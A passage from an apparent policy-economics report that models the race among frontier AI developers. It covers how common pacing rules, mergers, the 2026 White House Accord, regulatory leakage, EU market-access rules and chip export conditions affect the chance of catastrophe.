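In the small example, the benefit depends on whether the public developer replaces a private one or joins as an extra competitor. Suppose it spends only 10 percent of its resources on speed. If it replaces one of three equal private firms, the other two cut their spending on speed from 25 to 22 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 47.5 to 43.8 percent. If it instead joins two private firms and takes an equal share of the same pool, the chance of catastrophe stays near 44 percent, because the private firms have one more rival and speed up slightly.

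A public developer also has to stay cautious. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The public developer in the model has the opposite aim, which is to put safety first. UChicago Harris points to Switzerland as a country moving toward that kind of developer. Swiss public institutions released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, but it was well behind the best private models, so private developers had little reason to slow down for it.

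### Why racing developers hurry

Gan estimates how much a common rule would slow developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

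Using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both dangers. Delay allows more of it to build up but also adds months of exposure. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future earnings of all of them.

Suppose a developer considers finishing a month later. Its earnings would come later, which costs it 0.25 percent of their value at the discount rate Gan assumes. If all developers slowed down together, they would accept the delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer deciding alone wants a larger cut, because its delay protects every developer's earnings and it counts only its own. It also gives up part of its chance of winning. The smallest cut that makes a month's delay worthwhile is

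Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn. With three developers, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the result is 8.25 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of that, the ignored danger to other developers for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5.

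| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

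The research share has to fall so far under a common rule because compute doubles every six months. A developer that halves its share finishes only about four months later, since it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

For this scenario, Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that three racing developers would choose to spend half their compute on research. The 69 months is calculated from these inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose to spend half.

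The importance of the contest also depends on the assumed danger. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the ignored danger closes only 39 percent. The contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects, so Gan averages the figures and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. A common rule would still cut the risk in that case, from 25 percent to about 4.

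The common rule in the model serves the developers' interests, not everyone's. It leaves out the lives and property that a catastrophe would destroy outside the companies, and what users lose by waiting four more years for better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress but illustrates the harm of waiting with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later.

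### More developers, open publication and restraint by one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, whereas each new developer in Gan's model brings its own compute. Both find that more competitors mean more risk. Gan also tries a version in which every additional developer adds its own danger. Each developer may then do less research, but total risk still rises with every developer added, from one up to five.

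With a single developer, the formula gives the same answer as the common rule, because the developer has no rival to beat and nobody else's earnings to ignore. A government could therefore get the 69-month pace by merging all its developers, provided no foreign developer was in the race.

Open publication would have the same effect in its ideal form, where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Extra research would bring the finish and the danger forward for everyone in the same proportion, so each developer would weigh the two as a common rule would.

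In practice, publication is slower and less complete. Späth estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, so developers could still compete for a lead. At Gan's value of κ, a six-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6. A foreign developer could also gain a head start by reading everything that American developers publish while keeping its own findings private. Gan is concerned with developers losing control of their systems, but openness could also worsen the separate danger of criminals misusing published methods.

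If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris is more hopeful, reporting that if a firm credibly promises to slow down, its competitors should slow down too.

In Gan's model, rivals are more likely to match a developer's promise to go slightly slower when the industry has few developers. They slow down in response if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a developer's business, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, more than eight times.

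### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, is not legally binding. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as a moral commitment that allows for later legislation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

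According to Gan, each company promises in the accord to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties for breaking these promises, and it doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

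The accord also does not cover speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Each developer gains as much as before from getting ahead. Making the audits compulsory would not change this.

The audits could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer spent 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if developers didn't also raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, because faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous.

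Antitrust law may prevent developers that want a limit on speed from agreeing on one. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to release better products more slowly would look much more like a cartel. The US Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of research ventures and standards that qualify, instead of banning them outright, and Gan suggests treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output. A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty.

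Amodei, who signed the accord, had argued earlier that month that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. His argument could be right even though his company would benefit from a rule that also slowed its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### The case for keeping several developers

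The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the product replaces the monopolist's own sales. If a company earns 60 from its current model and would earn 100 from a better one, it gains 40 by releasing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. This weaker incentive to innovate is a strong reason to prevent mergers in markets for ordinary products, but it is also why a merger might help in a dangerous race. Anyone who wants a national champion to be both safer and just as inventive therefore has to explain what else would motivate it to innovate.

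Competition can also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accidents because customers notice unreliable products. It finds the opposite for rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan study only catastrophes, so their results don't show that a monopoly would make everyday AI products safer.

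Several developers also protect a country against one firm's mistakes. If three developers try different approaches, each with an independent 60 percent chance of working, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one works. But each additional developer could also cause a disaster. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding one, the chance that all three do is only 73 percent. A government that values several approaches for research might still want only one or two developers to train the most dangerous systems.

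The strongest argument against a single developer is that it would concentrate power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the fear that one company could gain a decisive lead and turn its economic dominance into political control. A state-owned developer would give that control to the government instead. When the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits, Anthropic could refuse, and the department could turn to other suppliers. The department would have had no other supplier if Anthropic had been the only developer, and nobody outside the government could have refused if the only developer had been state-owned.

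Measures short of a merger can provide some of its safety benefit. Tan finds that sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. In Gan's model, reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the developers stand to earn lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75 to 49 percent. Rules that let customers switch easily between models might have a similar effect, because they would make a temporary lead worth less.

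### Does a champion win more often?

A merger can make a country less likely to win. In the contest with two equal firms in each country, suppose the home state merges its two firms and the new firm is no more efficient than either was. The merged firm no longer has to outspend a domestic rival, so it spends 22, where the two firms together spent 37.5. The foreign firms spend more, and the home country's chance of winning falls from one half to one third. Economists call a similar result in ordinary markets the merger paradox.

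The next table shows the home country's payoff when the prize is 100. Any security premium is also 100, and any disaster loss lowers each country's payoff by 2 for each unit of total effort.

| | Neither state merges its firms | Only the home state does | Only the foreign state does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country's chance of winning | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total effort | 75 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50 |
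| Payoff with no premium or disaster loss | 12.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 25 |
| Payoff with the premium | 62.5 | 44.4 | 88.9 | 75 |
| Payoff with the premium and disaster loss | −87.5 | −88.9 | −44.4 | −25 |

A state that counts the premium but not the disaster loss does better by keeping its firms apart, whatever its rival does. Both states would gain if both merged their firms, but neither will. If each state also counts the disaster loss, merging is its best reply to a rival that has merged, but slightly worse than keeping its firms apart if the rival has not. Each state would therefore merge its firms if it trusted the other to do the same. Merging is a form of restraint in this contest, whereas the usual argument for a national champion is that a country needs one to win.

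That argument holds only if the merged firm gains some advantage from its size. To keep an even chance against two foreign firms, it would have to cut its cost per unit of effort by a third. Total effort would then return to 75, so the merger would save the country money without making the race any safer.

Size matters more if developers have a fixed amount of compute. Suppose two home firms have 50 units each and a foreign champion has 100. If a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its compute, because one huge training run beats two medium ones, merging raises the home country's chance from 33 percent to 50 percent. If it is proportional to the square root, because new ideas matter more, merging lowers the home country's chance from 59 percent to 50 percent. So a foreign merger is a reason to merge at home only in the first case.

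Two champions would still race each other. If they behaved like the two developers in Gan's table, they would finish in 28 months, much sooner than under a common rule. But each government would have only one firm to monitor and restrain, which could make an agreement between the governments easier to enforce. The United States was not seeking such an agreement in autumn 2026. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both Trump's refusal and the accord.

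### What governments are doing

The United States has kept its leading developers separate. The accord treats the signatories as independent companies, and the proposal to give the public shares in AI firms covers all the leading ones. Government support has gone more to the industry as a whole than to any single company.

China has tried assigning fields to particular companies. In 2017 its science ministry chose Baidu to lead a national platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. General-purpose models have since made these divisions less meaningful, because one model can work in all four fields. These companies now compete with one another and with younger developers such as DeepSeek. The city compute subsidies described earlier are also open to many firms.

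In Europe, merger law has hindered the creation of corporate champions. The European Commission blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, although the French and German governments wanted a company large enough to compete with China's CRRC. In 2025 the Commission began reviewing its merger guidelines, after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness urged it to give more weight to innovation. Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral of France, has grown through investment, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML in 2025. Europe has few frontier developers to merge, so more compute or capital would probably help it more than looser merger rules.

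## How regulation leaks to other countries

A government can slow its own developers but has no such control over developers abroad. In the contest with two firms in each country, foreign firms offset half of any cut in effort by home firms, because the prize had become easier to win. That leakage rate assumed that firms' locations and costs stayed fixed, but real regulation can change both.

### How development moves abroad

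A developer can move to another country to avoid stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls regulatory arbitrage. If the developer moves its whole operation, all of its effort leaks, and the home state can no longer inspect it. A developer could also keep its headquarters in place and move only its largest training runs.

Foreign rivals can win customers from regulated developers. If a safety rule delays a model by three months, for example, some customers will sign with a foreign competitor, which can spend the revenue on research. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that companies can easily move models between jurisdictions. It also cites an argument that companies will probably use the geographical limits of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to keep serving European customers without meeting its requirements.

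When a rule leads home developers to buy fewer chips, the price falls and foreign developers buy more. In the earlier example, suppliers could deliver 100 chips, and each country's developers wanted 80 − p chips at a price of p. If the rule cuts home demand to 60 − p, the price falls from 30 to 20. Home purchases then fall from 50 chips to 40 and foreign purchases rise from 50 to 60, so all of the reduction leaks abroad. If suppliers instead deliver two fewer chips for every 1 that the price falls, the price settles at 25. Home purchases then fall by 15 and foreign purchases rise by 5, so a third of the reduction leaks.

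Researchers may emigrate if rules at home leave them with smaller computing budgets or less interesting work. They take their practical skills with them. This channel is probably slow, but it is hard to reverse.

Regulation that slows the leader can also slow foreign developers, because they copy much of what the leader discovers and would have less to copy. They might then spend more on the race and still progress more slowly, in which case leakage would be positive measured by effort but negative measured by capability.

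### The scale of carbon leakage

The best available guide to the size of these effects is research on climate policy, where the leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of programs in which firms trade emission permits. An older review by Branger and Quirion covers climate policies more generally. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) models a Danish carbon tax. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, uses observed energy prices and trade.

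| Source | Method | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion | 310 estimates from 25 studies, mostly economic models | Typically 5 to 25%, average 14% |
| Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola | 25 modeling studies | −8 to 90%, average 27% |
| Misch and Wingender | Observed data from 38 countries | Average 25%; United States 7%, China 14% |
| *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* | Economic model of Denmark | About 70% |

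Misch and Wingender put the leakage rate for the United States at about 7 percent. For every 100 tons of carbon that American producers emit, the country's exports embody about 9 tons and its imports about 36. A 1 percent rise in energy prices cuts 0.52 of those 100 tons, reduces the carbon in exports by 0.03 tons and adds 0.006 tons to the carbon in imports. If foreign producers make up both amounts, they emit 0.036 tons more, which is 7 percent of the American reduction. The rate is much higher for small countries that trade a lot, such as Luxembourg at 44 percent.

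Leakage also falls as more countries take part. In the review by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, covering another 10 percent of world emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. According to Späth, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so if both adopted a rule, there would be few other places to do frontier development.

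The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that dirty industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola pooled studies of what firms actually did and found no significant effect on international trade, but a clear effect on investment. Firms opened more of their new subsidiaries in places without a permit scheme, especially in industries that can move easily. This happened even under China's pilot schemes, where permits cost only about $5 a ton. The trade result may understate the effect of strict rules, because most of those studies cover years when European governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits.

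Researchers have also found leakage in American electricity, which is cheap to send across state lines. After a group of northeastern states put a price on emissions, they got more of their electricity from power plants outside the group, mainly gas-fired ones. In one model of California's program, the leakage rate was 45 percent.

### Why AI may be different

AI services cross borders even more easily than electricity. Each developer's departure would also matter more, since a country with two frontier developers could lose half its industry if one left. And when one developer slows down, its foreign rivals respond because they are closer to winning the race. Climate models lack this response, since steel mills in India and Germany aren't racing for a prize.

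A developer that moves abroad to avoid regulation still needs chips, power and skilled staff. American developers would struggle to find all three on the same scale elsewhere, which is a reason to expect less leakage from the United States than from a small country. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a country's rules can bind foreign providers that sell or operate there, so a developer that moves away may still have to comply if it wants customers in that country.

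A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but AI development may be more dangerous in one country than in another. If each unit of foreign effort is twice as dangerous as a unit at home, a leakage rate of 50 percent cancels the benefit of restraint.

### A follower that copies the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of the takeoff period to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the gap each month.

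If a follower relies on copying, a leader that halts keeps its lead for longer than the follower's current speed suggests. In a simplified example, the leader is 30 points ahead, and the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from copying. At that speed, the follower is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, and by the time the gap is 15 points, it gains only 3 points a month. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months instead of six.

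In Gan's full model, the follower also starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. Gan took these figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario. They imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's knowledge, a share that nobody has measured directly. The share also depends heavily on the assumed lead. In a simpler version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

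Copying can't protect a very slow leader forever. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leader must spend at least 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research. The common rule that suited developers without a foreign rival set that share at only 0.06 percent. With a foreign rival, the leader would fall behind after about 14 months at that share.

The follower in this model doesn't react to the leader's restraint by investing more, buying cheaper chips or hiring the leader's researchers. The model therefore includes the channel that makes leakage negative but none that make it positive, so it may overstate the benefits of restraint by one country.

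### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Gan compares several rules the leader could adopt while the follower keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger each month at a set limit. A lag on research models requires developers to do their research with models from some months earlier. A compute floor reserves fixed shares of compute for safety and for customers throughout the takeoff, which leaves little for capability research.

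| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Compute floor (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Compute floor (0.85% research, 25% safety) | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
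| Safety share raised to 25%, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Research share of 2.5%, usual 5% for safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| Research share of 0.85%, usual 5% for safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |

If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would cut its risk from 75 percent to 65, and the lag would cut it to 68. With a rival, the same rules raise global risk from 80 percent to 97 under the ceiling and 87 under the lag.

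The reason is that ceilings and lags slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff, when its models are already very capable. In a full-speed takeoff, three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. Slowing the leader at this stage gives the follower time to catch up, so two highly dangerous programs run at once, and the follower has built up safety knowledge at only half the leader's usual rate. A compute floor spreads the delay over the whole period, including the early months when models are less dangerous.

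The compute floor also works by putting more compute into safety, which Gan credits for the floor's advantage over the 2.5 percent research share. A stricter floor isn't necessarily safer. If only 0.85 percent of compute goes to research, the leader causes almost no danger but moves so slowly that the follower causes a great deal.

In the first three columns of figures, the first country to finish is assumed to end the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to intervene against the other's program. In the last column, the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, and the race almost always ends in catastrophe. The ceiling and the lag make things worse only under the first assumption, whereas the compute floor beats racing under both. Gan reports only one setting each for the ceiling and the lag, so other settings might do better.

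Copying can also spread safety knowledge. If the follower remains dangerous, a compute floor that reserves 7.7 percent for research leaves a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 35 percent. Climate economists describe a similar effect, in which clean technology spreads from a regulated country and lowers emissions elsewhere.

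### When both countries hold back

A rule that binds both countries can't leak between them. If both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent. If the follower could still cause a catastrophe after the leader finishes, the same pause lowers the chance only to 79 percent.

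The two countries also have to trust each other not to cheat. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that secretly resumed research after 24 months would catch up in less than six months instead of 12. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent.

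The catch-up time shrinks as compute grows, so the countries need more monitoring to keep a 32 percent chance of timely detection. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above that. At the assumed cost of monitoring, an agreement is worthwhile until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never make one. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates aren't predictions.

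### How governments set rules against each other

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the market. A single country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion is expensive or if they fear tougher rules later.

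Governments have to weigh arbitrage against fragmentation. If they tolerate differences in their rules, companies can exploit the gaps, but if each insists on its own rules, companies have to build a separate product for each country or abandon some markets. Governments could avoid both problems by agreeing on common rules, or one large market could set a standard that companies adopt everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think neither outcome is likely soon, because governments see AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect countries to pursue their own policies on computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate mainly with allies where both sides gain.

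Governments may also adopt rules that mostly serve business, which Lancieri and colleagues call regulatory capture. Their examples include Ireland's privacy regulator and, in part, Mistral's influence on EU policy. Capture makes competition between governments harder to detect, because a state that relaxes a rule may fear losing its developers or may have been persuaded by developers that would have stayed anyway.

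### When a weak rule lowers safety

Even a rule that nobody evades can make AI less safe if it applies to only one of the companies building a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The developer raises safety to b at a cost of b², and the specialist then raises it to s at a cost of (s − b)². Customers pay for safety, so the product earns s.

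Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a safety level of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Then suppose the government requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself to sell anything. The specialist barely breaks even, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

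A weaker rule can do more damage. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.38 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 leaves safety unchanged because the developer gains nothing by relying on the rule. A floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25, because each company is willing to do more if the law guarantees that the other will too.

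The two companies in Laufer and colleagues' model could be in different countries, although the paper doesn't model countries. If European rules applied only to a European company that adapts an American model, the American developer could leave more of the safety work to the European company. The result doesn't apply directly to rival developers in two countries, because they compete for a prize instead of sharing revenue.

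### Has there been a race to the bottom?

In a race to the bottom, governments keep loosening their rules to attract or retain firms, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. The contest with a disaster loss had a similar outcome, with neither state willing to tax its two firms unilaterally.

The United States loosened its rules first, in January 2025, when an executive order began undoing several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues thought this might encourage companies to move to the United States, and noted that the EU had yet to respond. An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some of these duties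 had been due to start in August 2026.

The sequence fits a race to the bottom, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The amendment tightened the law in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of people. It also kept the August 2026 date on which the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A government mainly afraid of driving away frontier developers would probably have relaxed those rules first.

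Leakage is also a poor reason to relax many of the high-risk duties, because the harm occurs where the product is used. If a company stops selling a biased hiring tool in Europe, the tool no longer harms European applicants, even if the company still sells it elsewhere. Concern about costs for European businesses is a more plausible motive for relaxing these duties. In 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law on frontier AI, even though the developers it covers could move to another state.

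There is more evidence of companies withholding products than of developers relocating. ProMarket describes how Meta delayed AI tools in the EU, Apple held back its AI features there and OpenAI left China in 2024. The European delays didn't move Meta's or Apple's research abroad or noticeably change the world's race effort. Apple blamed competition law, not AI safety rules, and both companies brought versions of their products to Europe in 2025. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much regulation delays them, since a delayed product puts pressure on the government.

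Leakage may be easier to detect in new investment. In the carbon studies, investment moved even where trade hardly changed. A developer that keeps its European offices but builds its next data center elsewhere would not show up in a count of companies that had left.

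## Conditions on market access and measures at the border

A government that fears leakage can try to extend the effect of its rules beyond its own territory. It can set conditions on market access, charge imports the equivalent of any risk levy that domestic developers pay, or join other suppliers in withholding chips and other essential inputs from countries without adequate rules.

### Comply everywhere, make two versions or leave

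Suppose a developer earns revenue of 20 a year in the regulated market and 80 elsewhere, ignoring the cost of serving customers. To keep selling in the regulated market, it must spend F on tests, paperwork and safeguards. It has three options:

- It can sell the compliant product everywhere. If customers elsewhere would have preferred the old product, it loses L there and keeps 100 − F − L.
- It can make a separate version for the regulated market. The second version costs D to build and maintain, so it keeps 100 − F − D.
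- It can leave the regulated market and keep 80.

| Rule | F | L | D | Comply everywhere | Two versions | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 5 | 2 | 6 | 93 | 89 | 80 | Comply everywhere |
| Limits on what the product may do | 5 | 8 | 3 | 87 | 92 | 80 | Two versions |
| Limits that are expensive to meet | 15 | 8 | 6 | 77 | 79 | 80 | Leave |

The developer complies everywhere if L is less than D and the market is worth more than F + L. Under the first rule, it would abandon any market worth less than 7, so a small country that copied the rule might lose the product.

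A condition on sale avoids the usual leakage because it applies to foreign developers too. If the winner of the race bears the cost of the first rule, the prize falls from 100 to 93 for every firm. In the contest with two firms in each country, total effort then falls by 7 percent, from 75 to 69.75, and foreign firms slow down as much as home firms. But the winner can always leave the market. If that market provides a fifth of the prize, the prize never falls below 80, so in this model even the strictest rules can reduce total effort by at most a fifth. The rules can improve safety further if compliance makes the AI models themselves safer.

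### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set standards for the rest of the world through the size of its market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the idea to the AI Act, then only a proposal. It distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law.

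Building on Bradford's work, they list five conditions that favor the de facto effect. It is more likely when the market is large, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulator is competent. It is also more likely when customers keep buying even if a rule makes the product more expensive or less useful, and when separate versions are expensive, so that D is high.

For AI, D depends largely on when in development a rule takes effect. A developer can add a notice to a chatbot for European users at almost no cost. But if a rule affects how it trains the underlying model, it may have to train and maintain two models, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. They therefore expected only a weak effect from most transparency duties and a stronger one from rules on medical devices, some worker-management software, and possibly general-purpose models. They thought an effect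 on Chinese companies less likely, because the largest ones either operate domestically or already sell different products abroad.

They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially smaller trading partners. They thought the US federal government was unlikely to do so, but that California might.

### What has happened since 2022

Nobody can test most of these predictions yet, because they concern high-risk products and the EU has postponed the duties on those products. Evidence from privacy law is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans two of the main rights in the EU's data protection law, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treated visitors in different countries. The sites made about half as many connections to tracking companies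 for visitors in Germany or Spain as for those outside the EU. Only 28 percent showed cookie banners in every country. For many of the others, the law was what the study calls a "Brussels shield," protecting only Europeans. This fits the second row of the table, because a website can easily detect a visitor's country and tracking is profitable.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of the AI Act in developers' privacy documents and found "only faint traces." Mistral, a European company, was the only one to mention the Act explicitly. But privacy policies are weak evidence of the Act's effects, because it mainly requires frontier developers to assess and reduce severe risks.

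For frontier models, the better evidence is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, thereby promising to report serious incidents and reassess risks after them. A developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested it for everyone else, so this case resembles the first row. However, both companies already had their own safety policies, so it is hard to say how much difference the EU made.

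California's SB 53 fits Siegmann and Anderljung's guess about that state, and in one respect it goes further than the EU AI Act. It explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the Act does not, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

### Charging for risk at the border

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the main working example of a charge against leakage. It covers steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. An importer works out how much carbon dioxide the producer emitted in making the goods, then pays the price that European producers pay for emission permits, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Suppose 1,000 tons of steel caused 2 tons of emissions each, permits cost €80 and the exporting country charged €10. The importer owes

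1,000 × 2 × (80 − 10) = €140,000.

This is the full charge, which will apply from 2034. The EU began phasing it in this year as it withdraws the free permits its own producers receive, so importers now pay only a small part of it.

A state with a risk levy on AI development would struggle to impose a matching charge at the border. Steel passes through customs, but a customer in Paris may use a model that an American company trained in Texas and runs in Ireland. If the model is a free download, there is no sale to tax and often no importer except the user. In August 2025 the EU and the United States also promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

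The formula also needs a quantity to multiply, and AI risk has no agreed unit comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide. Training compute is the obvious substitute, and the AI Act already uses it to identify the models that need most scrutiny, but two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in danger. Officials would also have to trust a foreign developer's records. The carbon scheme partly addresses this problem by requiring importers without verified data to use deliberately high default figures. A state could likewise assume the worst about a developer that did not open its records.

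Even with a good measure, the state would have to decide how much of a training run to charge for. Each ton of steel adds emissions, but a developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries. Suppose home developers pay a levy of 10 on a training run, and a foreign developer makes a fifth of its sales in the home market. A charge in proportion to those sales would collect only 2 and leave the foreign developer with most of its advantage. A charge of 10 would remove that advantage, but if five countries each charged 10, the developer would pay 50 for one run. No import charge would help home developers compete in third countries against rivals that pay no levy.

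### Refusing chips to countries without rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a remedy that targets development instead of sales. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement," participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without adequate frontier regulation. A new international agency would set the standards and check compliance. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards.

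The agreement would develop in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Random audits would follow, and then security features on the chips, such as location verification. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only at the last stage.

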